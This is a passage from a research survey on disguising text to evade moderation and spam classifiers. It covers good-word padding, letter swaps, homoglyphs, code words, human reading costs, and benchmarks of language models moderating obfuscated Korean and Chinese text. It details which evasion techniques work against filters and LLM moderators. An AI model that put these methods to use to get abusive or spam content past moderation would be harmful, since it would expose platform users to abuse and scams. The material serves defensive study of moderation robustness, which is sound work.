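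Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, observed that companies selling other kinds of filter said adding words to spam worked, while those with naive Bayes filters said it didn't. Paul Graham, who had popularised naive Bayes filters, argued in 2002 that neutral words would not help, because a spammer would need words especially common in the recipient's legitimate email, such as the names of friends, and would have no way of knowing them. In Graham-Cumming's test, only 0.04 per cent of spam padded with random words got through.

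In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short spam message in thousands of ways and ran the versions through two filters. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which could also label a message "unsure", accepted none of the 1,000 versions with 100 random dictionary words as legitimate, but it accepted 858 with 400 dictionary words and 943 with 100 common English words. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test emails had hardly any header information, which real filters rely on heavily. A single message is also a small basis for a general conclusion.

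Lowd and Meek published a much larger study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, in 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers using Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The researchers set both filters to flag 10 per cent of legitimate email, a high rate that they blamed partly on labelling errors. They used the weights to estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

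| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | made spam easier to catch | made spam easier to catch |
| Words frequent in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Good words found with about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found with more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

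The ranges cover four collections of English text from which a spammer might choose words. Random words backfired because they were already so common in spam that they had become a sign of it. This differs from Wittel and Wu's result for SpamBayes, probably because the filters were trained on different email.

Maximum entropy was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary email, missing 31 per cent less spam, but it was easier to evade for a spammer who could test words on it, because it gave some words much larger negative weights. Its most negative word alone supplied 63 per cent of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. Graham was therefore right that the choice of words matters, but when many users share a filter, the same good words work for all of them.

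Adding "soup" four times has the same effect on the invented classifier as adding four different good words. If the classifier counted each word only once, the score would fall only to 0.85. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes how the filter POPFile was vulnerable to a single word because it counted repeats, while SpamBayes ignored repeats within a message.

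Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy: retraining the filter often on padded spam, so that overused good words count less as evidence of legitimate email. This can make the filter flag legitimate email that contains the same words. Graham-Cumming cites a test in which training on padded spam lowered the share of flagged messages that were spam from 84 to 67 per cent.

### Appended words and hate speech

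More than a decade later, Gröndahl and colleagues found the same weakness in the seven hate-speech classifiers they had tested with misspellings. They added between 10 and 50 common English words to the end of each hateful text. The F1 scores of the two character-level models, which had resisted inserted spaces, fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.50. Reading characters doesn't protect against this padding, because the added words are correctly spelled and the models have learned that their character sequences are harmless. The scores of the four neural networks that read words fell by between 0.12 and 0.51. Words taken from the harmless part of the training data lowered every score further, though not always by much.

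The remaining classifier's score fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. It sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and ordinary, and most of its training examples were offensive. Common words are poor evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them did little to favour "offensive", the main alternative to "hateful".

The paper's best-known result, that appending the word "love" defeats hate-speech detection, comes only from tests on text with the spaces also removed. Adding "love" to that text lowered the character models' scores by at most 0.02, to 0.52 and 0.55. The word models already scored at or near zero without it, so "love" had almost no measurable effect. Removing the spaces and adding "love" together lowered Perspective's scores for nine rude phrases from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. The paper gives no Perspective scores for removing the spaces alone, so the effect of "love" on those scores is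 unknown.

Based on the results with longer padding, Gröndahl and colleagues suggest going back to methods that search only for signs of hate. Adding hate to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but a hateful message stays hateful when ordinary words are added. A classifier that weighs all the words together misses this difference because it responds to how much of the message is hateful, rather than whether any of it is. The word list does search only for signs of hate, but it also flags harmless text, such as the title *The Idiot*.

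### Random changes and chosen ones

Developers often test a classifier by altering texts at random. Suppose a test replaces one randomly chosen word of "You are an idiot" with a neutral word, and the classifier misses the insult only when the replaced word is "idiot". The evasion rate is then 25 per cent. For the eight-word sentence "He should never have called you an idiot", it is 12.5 per cent. Anyone who wants to get the insult through will change "idiot" every time, so the random test underestimates how often deliberate evasion succeeds.

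Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) measured this gap on two classifiers in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*. In one experiment they deleted words either at random or in the order given by LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. Although they deleted words rather than adding them, the experiment shows how much the effect of a change depends on which words it affects. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the more vulnerable classifier, a neural network that reads a text in both directions.

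| Texts | Unaltered | 1 random word deleted | 1 chosen word deleted | 8 random words deleted | 8 chosen words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 89.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| Long film reviews | 90.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Reviews of businesses | 96.6 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries, by topic | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

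On the long film reviews and the business reviews, deleting one chosen word did more damage than deleting eight random ones. The results for the short sentences are harder to interpret because the sentences averaged 18 words, and removing eight may leave even a person unsure of the verdict. With the other classifier, FastText, the choice of words made a clear difference only when eight were deleted from the short sentences. Both models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current classifiers.

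A random test measures the average effect of many possible changes, but a deliberate author needs only one that works. The author knows which words are insulting, can choose padding that looks harmless, and can learn from earlier attempts if the system reveals what got through. In Lowd and Meek's tests, adding random words made spam easier to catch, while adding nine well-chosen words got half of it past the filter. Random tests are still a reasonable guide to the effect of accidents such as typing errors.

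### Scoring passages separately

A classifier can resist dilution by scoring each passage separately and using the highest score. If the averaging classifier scores the insult and the soup recipe separately, it gives them 0.92 and 0.12, so the message scores 0.92 however long the recipe is. Good words in the recipe can't offset the insult either, because they affect only the recipe's score.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested spam filters on 36,674 emails. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90 per cent of the messages it flagged were spam. An ordinary filter caught 98.6 per cent of the spam before the words were added and 56.7 per cent afterwards. Since half the spam had no added words, the filter must have missed most of the half that did. A filter that split each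 email in the middle and scored the halves separately still caught 67.3 per cent. It caught 50.6 per cent when the researchers scattered the good words through the message instead of adding them at the end, because both halves then contained enough good words to hide the spam.

A third filter sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups and scored each group. It still caught 92.7 per cent of the spam, down from 96.3, wherever the good words were placed. Ignoring the neutral and legitimate words made the filter immune to padding, but it then caught at most 75.7 per cent of spam, because the words that spammers exploit also help a filter to recognise ordinary email.

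Scoring more passages makes a false positive more likely. A 100-word book review that mentions *The Idiot* once, and contains no other weighted word, scores 0.14 as a whole under the averaging formula. But its sentence "Dostoevsky wrote The Idiot" scores 0.88 by itself, which is enough to flag the whole review. If each harmless passage had a 1 per cent chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, the chance of a text being flagged would be 9.6 per cent with 10 passages and 39.5 per cent with 50. Passages by the same writer tend to resemble one another, so the real increase would usually be smaller. A higher threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more insults.

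Jorgensen and colleagues combined the scores of the parts instead of taking the highest. They multiplied together the probabilities that each part was harmless, then subtracted the result from 1. Under this rule, several low scores can produce a high combined score. Six passages scoring 0.12 each would give 0.54, enough to flag the message even though no single passage came near the threshold.

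## How much obfuscation a reader can follow

Most disguises, unlike padding, make text harder to read, and if a writer changes too much, neither the classifier nor the audience can understand it. Psychologists have measured this difficulty by timing people as they read altered text. Their studies weren't about moderation, but they show which changes readers barely notice and which ones stop them.

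### The order of letters

In September 2003 a message written in jumbled words spread across the internet, claiming that research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that Cambridge had done no such research, and they tested the claim. Thirty students at Durham University read 80 sentences while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, about 40 per cent of all the words.

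| Letters swapped | Example | Words read per minute | Fall in speed (%) | Pauses of the eye per sentence | Average pause (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 |
| In the middle | probelm | 227 | 11 | 11.4 | 244 |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26 | 12.6 | 246 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36 | 13.0 | 259 |

Every kind of swap slowed the students down. They answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few words. Since the short words kept their normal spelling, these figures probably understate how much jumbling a whole text would hinder reading.

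The original message seemed easy to read partly because of how its author had jumbled it. Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, found that eight of the 15 words in one of its sentences had their letters in the normal order. Words of two or three letters can't change under the message's rule, and they include most of the small grammatical words that help a reader predict what comes next. Many of the swaps involved neighbouring letters and preserved the sound of the word, as in "toatl" for "total". Davis also printed sentences that follow the same rule but are much harder to read, including one with "magltheuansr" for "manslaughter".

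Davis traced the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson reported that scrambling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on whether skilled readers understood a text. This finding is compatible with the Durham results, because a person can read more slowly and still understand.

Researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explain this tolerance as a way of saving time. The eye and brain supply uncertain evidence, and a reader gathers only enough to settle on one word. Someone who has identified the letters of "idoit" but is unsure of their order can stop there, because "idiot" is the only common English word that fits. The method fails when two words share the same letters. "Slat" could be the intended word or a jumbled "salt", and the reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which.

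*Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) found that swapping letters at the beginning of a word slowed readers most and swapping them in the middle slowed readers least, both in young adults and in people aged 65 and over. One likely reason is that the outer letters of a word have a space on one side, so fewer neighbouring letters interfere with them. The first letter also seems to help readers narrow down which word it could be. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, which the paper cites, filling the spaces between words with # signs removed the last letter's advantage over the middle letters but not the first letter's.

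Warrington and colleagues also asked their 40 participants to reread the sentences and circle any word they didn't understand. Thirty-one participants circled none of the words with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two. On average, participants circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam". A single swap therefore slows readers but rarely stops them from understanding the word.

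Swapping middle letters, which readers tolerate best, changes the most trigrams for the invented classifier, because a middle letter belongs to more trigrams than an outer one. The classifier misses "idoit" but flags "idito", which swaps the last two letters, and "diiot", which swaps the first two. Those two spellings each keep two of the original trigrams and score 0.52, which is high enough to be flagged.

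### The shape and sound of letters

Replacing letters slows readers far more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing some of the middle letters with similarly shaped ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem", doubled reading time. Dissimilar letters tripled it when they were in the middle, as in "prkylem", and quadrupled it when they were at the beginning, as in "fyoblem". Readers can fairly easily put the right letters back in order, but they can't rely on context alone to supply missing ones.

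Digits that look like letters seem to be an exception. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested them on 52 Spanish-speaking students who had no experience of this writing style. A string such as "M4T3R14L" appeared on a screen for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice, before the normal word "MATERIAL" replaced it. The students then pressed a button to say whether "MATERIAL" was a real word. They should answer faster if the brain treats the string as the same word. The table gives the average response times from the second of two experiments.

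| String shown first | Response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| The same word | 558 |
| Word with look-alike digits | 563 |
| Word with look-alike symbols | 556 |
| Word with unrelated digits | 599 |
| Word with unrelated symbols | 581 |
| Word with unrelated letters | 607 |

The digits slowed responses by 5 milliseconds in this experiment and 4 in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Unrelated digits helped much less, so the effect depends on a digit's resemblance to a letter. Perea and colleagues thought knowledge of the whole word might help the brain correct the digits. But Kinoshita and Lagoutaris, in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, found as large an effect with single letters as with three-letter words. If they are right, the correction happens letter by letter and would also work in a name or slang word the reader has never seen.

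These experiments measured how a glimpse of a disguised word affects the response to a normal one. They don't show that a sentence full of digits reads at normal speed, and Perea and colleagues suspected that several digits in a row might work less well.

Accents hardly affect readers. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, asked six people with native or near-native English to restore altered sentences. When a program had added accents or similar marks to 40 or 80 per cent of the letters, they restored 75 per cent of the sentences perfectly. They copied only 72.5 per cent of unaltered sentences perfectly, because people make mistakes such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark.

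In harder versions, a program replaced characters with others chosen from 30,000 in Unicode, some of which looked like a different letter from the original. Even with 80 per cent of the characters replaced, people recovered at least 93 per cent of them on average. At 93 per cent, if the errors fell at random, about three in ten five-letter words would contain one. Numbers were especially hard to recover, probably because the rest of a word helps a reader guess a missing letter, but the rest of a price or phone number doesn't help with a missing digit. A victim could therefore understand a disguised scam message but be unable to read the number they have to call.

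Readers can also recover a word from its sound. In *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021), 27 paid online workers restored sentences disguised in nine ways. They handled respelling by sound better than the researchers' restoration program did, but had difficulty with words whose letters were all randomly reordered, including the first and last. When they failed, they tended to write something fluent but wrong. For example, one headline began "china gives us regulators access" before it was heavily altered, and a worker restored this as "hain gives us regulators escape". A reader who makes this kind of mistake may not notice it.

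The workers took an average of 44 minutes to restore about 60 sentences, or roughly 45 seconds each, including typing. Most people scrolling through comments would give up much sooner, so restoration tests probably overestimate how many readers would decipher a disguised post.

### Spaces, layout and combined changes

Removing the spaces between words, which defeated the older word-reading classifiers, also slows human readers. *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019) cites earlier findings that people read such text about 40 to 70 per cent more slowly. Spaces guide the reader's eyes to the next word. Without them, a reader has to recognise a word to know where it ends.

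Mirault and colleagues expected swapped letters to disrupt reading more in text without spaces, and tested this on 32 French-speaking students. Swapping letters in a word added 67 milliseconds to the total time a student spent looking at it in normally spaced sentences, and 83 milliseconds in sentences without spaces. After each sentence, the students said whether a particular word had appeared in it. They were right 98 per cent of the time with spaces and 90 per cent without. Two disguises together can slow a reader by more than the sum of the delays each causes alone.

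Researchers reported in 2026 that visual layout can keep a message recognisable to people while classifiers largely miss it.

### Comparing the costs

The table below lists these findings with those for the other types of obfuscation. It converts the Durham reading speeds into extra reading time, so a fall from 255 to 163 words per minute appears as 56 per cent more time.

| Change | Cost to the reader | Basis |
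|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs and zero-width characters | None for most sighted readers, but screen readers may mispronounce or skip the word | Mostly assumed from appearance |
| Accented letters | No measurable loss | Six people restoring sentences |
| Look-alike digits | Very small | Responses to single words |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 12% more time for the middle of the word, 35% for the end, 56% for the beginning | Eye tracking |
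| Spaces removed | About 40–70% slower | Earlier reading experiments |
| Letters replaced with wrong letters | Two to four times the reading time | A 1975 reading experiment |
| All letters in random order | Readers often fail to recover the word | Online workers restoring sentences |
| Synonyms and paraphrases | Nothing to decode, but the meaning may change | Readers' ratings of meaning |
| Code words | None for people who know the code, most of the meaning for others | How codes work |
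| Added words | Nothing to decode, but more to read | Not timed in these experiments |

How hard a disguise is to read doesn't predict how much it affects the classifier. A homoglyph lowers the invented word classifier's score as much as a random jumble does, though the reader can't see the homoglyph and may not be able to decode the jumble. Within one kind of disguise, however, altering more words should make a message harder to read and harder to classify.

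### A threshold for comprehension

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* describes an attempt to measure both effects. The researchers wrote 20 English sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing common misinformation about Covid-19. GPT-4o identified all 20 as misinformation and picked the six words in each that most influenced its verdict. Starting with the most influential word, a researcher then made five versions of each sentence, altering from about 10 to 50 per cent of it. Repeating this for each of seven strategies produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered sentences.

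Seven language models then carried out two tasks. They included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In the first task, each model classified a sentence as misinformation or not. In the second, it stood in for a human reader and tried to restore every altered word. A restoration counted as correct if it was more than 95 per cent similar to the original.

The researchers expected comprehension to follow an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve:

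share understood = 1/(1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, roughly the number of altered words, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. When d equals β, the exponent is 0 and the share is 50 per cent. The researchers call this point "Majority Understandable Modulation"; beyond it, most readers no longer understand the text. They fitted a similar curve to the first task to find the point at which half the statements pass as harmless. The table gives both points for GPT-4o-mini.

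| Strategy | Altered words at which half the statements pass | Altered words at which half the restorations fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as a known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrased words | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Respelling by sound | 5.2 (an extrapolation) | not reached |
| Unfamiliar respelling | not reached | not reached |

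Code words confused the stand-in reader well before they got past the classifier, and the order was the same in all seven models. After a single code word, GPT-4o-mini restored only 40 per cent of the statements correctly, while its fitted curve puts the share passing the classifier at about 7 per cent. If the two results were independent, about 3 statements in 100 would both pass and make sense. The exact thresholds are uncertain, since an appendix to the paper gives 3.7 code words instead of 2.7 for the same model, but the higher figure would only widen the gap.

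GPT-4o-mini could still restore most of the words in unfamiliar respellings at the highest level of obfuscation, but it also caught over 80 per cent of the statements. Many of these respellings use well-known substitutions, such as 3 for e, that language models have evidently learned.

These two results leave a writer few ways to evade a model and still be understood by strangers. Respellings that readers can recognize are also recognizable to the model, while a code word hides the meaning from both. The fit is far from perfect, though. Detection fell consistently as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and restoration did so in 33. Some curves for unfamiliar and phonetic respellings fitted the data worse than a flat line.

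The figure for paraphrases is a misleading measure of comprehension because the test measures how well the model can recover the original wording. Someone who reads "You are a fool" understands the insult without knowing that the original word was "idiot", but the test would count "fool" as a failure unless the model restored "idiot". The earlier surveys of synonym substitution are better evidence of comprehension because they asked people about meaning.

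The experiment's main limit is that it included no human readers. A language model may fail to decode something that a person would recognise from a shared joke or last week's news, and may decode text that a hurried person would give up on. The same models served as readers and moderators, so their results in the two roles are likely to be correlated. The sentences all covered one much-discussed subject, so a model might recognise a familiar false claim from the few unaltered words. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and GPT-4o-mini, the source of the most detailed results, dates from 2024.

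### Strangers and people who share a code

The point at which half the readers lose the meaning also depends on who the readers are. The researchers draw on the linguist Herbert Clark's idea of common ground, the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. More common ground moves the comprehension curve to the right, so the group can follow more heavily altered messages, but it doesn't change the classifier's score.

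Suppose the school where "lamp" means "idiot" has 200 pupils, who all know the code. "You are a lamp" gets past the invented classifier, and every pupil understands it. But if the post also reaches 100,000 strangers who don't know the code, 99.8 per cent of its readers will miss the insult.

A spammer can't teach strangers a code, so the message has to use disguises that people can decode by sight or sound, or ordinary words that need no decoding. A harasser may need only one person to understand, and the victim may already know the code. A public commentator's regular viewers can learn a code name such as "the Island Man", but newcomers can't work it out.

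A code can also spread beyond the people who started it, as "unalive" has. More readers then understand it, but moderators can learn it too.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* suggests that moderation benefits when it pushes abusive users away from loose paraphrase and towards fixed codes. Those users then have to invent and teach the code, and outsiders must make an effort to join in. This is a reasonable aim against misinformation, which does more harm the more people understand it. It helps less against a closed group whose members already know the code, because they lose nothing when outsiders can't follow it.

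## Language models as classifiers of obfuscated text

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text that includes slang, typing errors and abbreviations, so they can often read messages that get past a word list. To moderate a message such as "You are an idoit", a model must recover the word "idiot" and recognise that the insult breaks the operator's rules, even when the operator asks only for a verdict and doesn't mention odd spelling. A model that recovered 95 per cent of disguised insults and correctly judged 90 per cent of those would catch about 86 per cent overall. It would catch fewer if it looked for disguised words only when asked to.

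### Scrambled text in 2023

The best-known test of recovery is now history. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters in 418 sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked language models to restore them. They measured the result by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

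recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

The recovery rate measures how much of the scrambling a model undoes. If a scrambled sentence is 40 changes away from the original and the restored one is 2 away, the rate is 95 per cent. GPT-4 exceeded 95 per cent even when every letter was in random order, which human readers often fail to unscramble. The other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, did much worse as the scrambling became more severe.

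A second task was closer to moderation because the models had to use scrambled text without being told to restore it first. They answered 346 multiple-choice questions about news passages. GPT-4 was more accurate with a readable passage than with one of random letters, and it kept 87.8 per cent of that gain when every word was scrambled. The answer options were spelled normally, though, which may have helped it recognise names in the passage. On a set of maths problems, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent.

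Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that language models rebuild scrambled words mainly from the form of the word, whereas people also use context when the form isn't enough. Scrambling keeps all the original letters, so disguises that replace letters may be harder for a model to read. Small models can learn to read scrambled words too. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, versions of BERT trained on scrambled text performed nearly as well as one trained on clean text.

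### Recovering words without being asked

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, they put an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school maths problems. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B fell from 94.1 to 43.4 per cent when it answered without its "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent.

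Much as in *Broken Tokens?*, unusual tokens alone reduced the larger models' accuracy only slightly. When the researchers split clean text into single characters, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent.

Qwen3-30B sometimes wrote out a clean copy of the problem before answering, without being asked. It solved 93 per cent of the problems when the copy was correct, 28 per cent when the copy contained errors and 33 per cent when it wrote no copy. Some problems may have been easier both to copy and to solve. But an instruction to remove the noise first raised the model's overall accuracy on the same problems from 43.4 to 66.0 per cent, and a worked example raised it to 78.8 per cent. The model could evidently decode many of the problems that it got wrong when asked only for the solution.

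A model that can restore "You are an idoit" on request might still let it through when moderating. One possible reason is that many moderators output only a label, so they can't write out the clean text before judging it. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on several tasks with simulated typing errors. GPT-5.4's thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest loss of any leading model in the test. Across the models, losses were largest on maths problems and smallest on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Moderation is more like answering those questions, so the losses on maths probably exaggerate the effect on a moderator.

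### How Korean script allows other disguises

Korean letters combine into square blocks, each representing a syllable. The block 한, for example, contains the consonant ㅎ, the vowel ㅏ and the consonant ㄴ. Unicode gives each block its own code point, so changing one letter inside it produces a different character. Some Korean consonants come in sets of three with similar sounds, so a writer can swap them and readers can still recognize the word by sounding it out.

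Whole blocks can also look alike, so Koreans sometimes write 멍멍이 ("doggy") as 댕댕이, replacing 멍 with 댕. Some blocks become other readable blocks when turned on their side or upside down, which English words rarely do. Chinese allows other changes. *SinoGlyphBench* gives the example of splitting 加 ("add") into its two parts, 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth").

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes KOTOX, a dataset that sorts ways of disguising Korean text into five categories. The last column of the table gives the share of texts in each category that HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, misclassified after training on KOTOX.

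| Category | What changes | Nearest English equivalent | HateBERT's errors, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Letters inside a block, with similar pronunciation | "krazy kat" | 27 |
| Shape | Letters or blocks replaced by look-alikes, or rotated | "id1ot" | 29 |
| Other scripts and languages | Korean in Latin or Chinese characters, or foreign words in Korean letters | "see you mañana" | 29 |
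| Order and spacing | Syllables swapped or spaces moved | "fnuny sentnece" | 35 |
| Added symbols | Hearts, brackets and emoticons around words | "what ♡ a fool" | 36 |

Lee and colleagues started with 7,555 pairs of neutral and toxic Korean sentences from an earlier dataset, in which a language model had written the toxic versions. Three native speakers looked for faults, such as "neutral" sentences that were already rude. After the team also removed repeats and very short sentences, 2,294 pairs remained. A program then made three disguised copies of each pair, using two, three and four rules, for a total of 6,882 pairs. It applied the same rules to both sentences in a pair, so a classifier can't score well by treating odd spelling as a sign of abuse.

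### KOTOX's three tasks

The first task is to classify a disguised sentence as toxic or neutral. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with the score for ordinary text in brackets. Two of the classifiers are toxicity detectors, one based on RoBERTa and the other on XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

| Classifier, tested in 2025 | No Korean training from the researchers | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on obfuscated text | Trained on both |
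|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 36.3 (36.6) | 65.9 (76.7) | 71.7 (77.2) | 71.3 (78.4) |
| RoBERTa-based | 33.6 (33.3) | 70.0 (91.9) | 85.0 (92.0) | 86.9 (92.7) |
| XLM-R-based | 56.8 (79.3) | 53.7 (95.1) | 89.6 (96.3) | 88.1 (96.2) |

Classifiers trained to recognise ordinary Korean abuse did not reliably recognise disguised abuse. XLM-R's score of 53.7 is uncertain because it had a standard deviation of 27 points over three runs, but the other two classifiers varied less and showed the same pattern. Training on disguised examples improved all three without making them worse on ordinary text.

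The second task is to restore disguised neutral sentences. Lee and colleagues scored the results with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of characters a restored sentence shares with the original. Qwen2.5 is a multilingual model, while EXAONE 3.5 and Bllossom specialise in Korean.

| Reader, tested in 2025 | No examples | Five examples | Further training on KOTOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
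| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | – |
| Three native speakers | 82.1 | – | – |

Native speakers restored a sample of 500 sentences far better than GPT-4.1, the best of the models. Further training raised Bllossom's score from 15.8 to 30.6 on 144 reviews from sites such as Google Maps and Agoda, which people had disguised themselves. This gain was smaller than the gain on the dataset's own disguises.

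Most of the models' mistakes were hard to spot. The trained Qwen2.5 nearly always wrote fluent Korean, and disguised characters remained in only 1 per cent of its output, but it often substituted other words for those it couldn't recover. For example, it turned the English word "seafood", written in Korean letters, into the Korean for "beef". A moderator who saw only the restored sentence would have no reason to suspect an error.

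In the third task, sanitisation, a model must turn a disguised toxic sentence into ordinary, inoffensive Korean. Giving the models five examples brought their output closer to the reference sentences but also made it more toxic according to Perspective API. GPT-4.1's toxicity score rose from 6.9 to 7.4 out of 100, and the other three models' scores rose too. Lee and colleagues inspected the output by hand and found that the models often recovered the words but kept the insult. Perspective may also have given some poor restorations low scores because it couldn't recognise the words, so the lower scores without examples do not prove that the models had removed more abuse.

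Further training reduced the three open models' toxicity scores to between 4.3 and 6.4, but about 80 per cent of the outputs in the error analysis were still closer to the toxic original than to the inoffensive reference.

### Does a model that can decode a text judge it correctly?

The sanitisation results show that recovering an insult doesn't guarantee removing it. They are weaker evidence that a model misjudges what it has recovered, because it could recognise an insult and still fail to rewrite it politely. Among KOTOX's categories, added symbols caused HateBERT the most classification errors, yet Qwen2.5 removed them almost perfectly. These are different models, so the contrast doesn't show that either one can decode a text and then misjudge it.

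In 2026, *SinoGlyphBench* tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on disguised Chinese posts. Each model had to copy the visible text, write out the intended message and then choose one of four labels. The researchers recorded the first step at which each answer went wrong.

| First error, twelve models combined, 2026 | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
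| Copying the visible text | 24.8 |
| Recovering the message | 12.0 |
| Choosing the label | 32.8 |
| None | 30.4 |

On these figures, the models recovered the message but got the label wrong in about a third of their answers. Many of those errors were probably unrelated to the disguise, because the benchmark's results for each label imply that the models labelled only about 50 per cent of the posts correctly before disguise and about 45 per cent after. The two people who first labelled each post also disagreed often, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

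The test for recovery was also lenient, requiring only 70 per cent similarity to the original message. In one example, GPT-5.5 left several disguised characters undecoded and called a hostile post benign. The benchmark counted this as an error of judgement, although incomplete decoding could explain it.

Warning the models that a text might be disguised helped only a little. With look-alike characters from other scripts, the models kept on average 76.2 per cent of their originally correct labels without the warning and 77.6 per cent with it. GPT-5.5 gained more in the hardest condition, rising from 66.7 to 76.8 per cent. Both prompts asked the models to give the recovered message before the label, so the results don't measure how well the models would do if asked only to classify.

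A model can also read every word and miss what the writer means. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain", which contains no insulting word. They trained a model to write indirect Chinese abuse and disguised the results, for instance by replacing "brain" with an emoji. The table shows the share of toxic texts each system missed.

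| System, tested in 2026 | Indirect wording (%) | Indirect wording with disguise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's moderation service | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Baidu's moderation service | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.8 | 41.6 |

The disguise raised the average by only about one percentage point, from 68.4 to 69.5 per cent, so perfect decoding would have left most of the misses in place. These figures are miss rates, not evasion rates, and the texts were unusually difficult because Kang and colleagues had rewarded their model for getting past another classifier, GPT-4o-mini.

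The evidence supports a gap between models' ability to decode obfuscated text and their ability to classify it, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is when a model gives only a verdict. To measure this directly, researchers could ask the same model to restore each message in one conversation and only to classify it in another, then count the messages it restored correctly but misclassified. All the models above came out before autumn 2026, so their scores don't show how well later models would do.

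### Small moderation models and large general ones

A platform can use a small classifier trained for moderation, a large general model given a written policy, or both. After training on KOTOX, some small classifiers matched or outperformed GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt. This comparison favours the small classifiers, because they had learned from thousands of texts disguised by the same rules as the test texts. In Kang and colleagues' test, the fairly small Qwen3-8B missed fewer toxic texts than GPT-5.4, but their table leaves out false positives.

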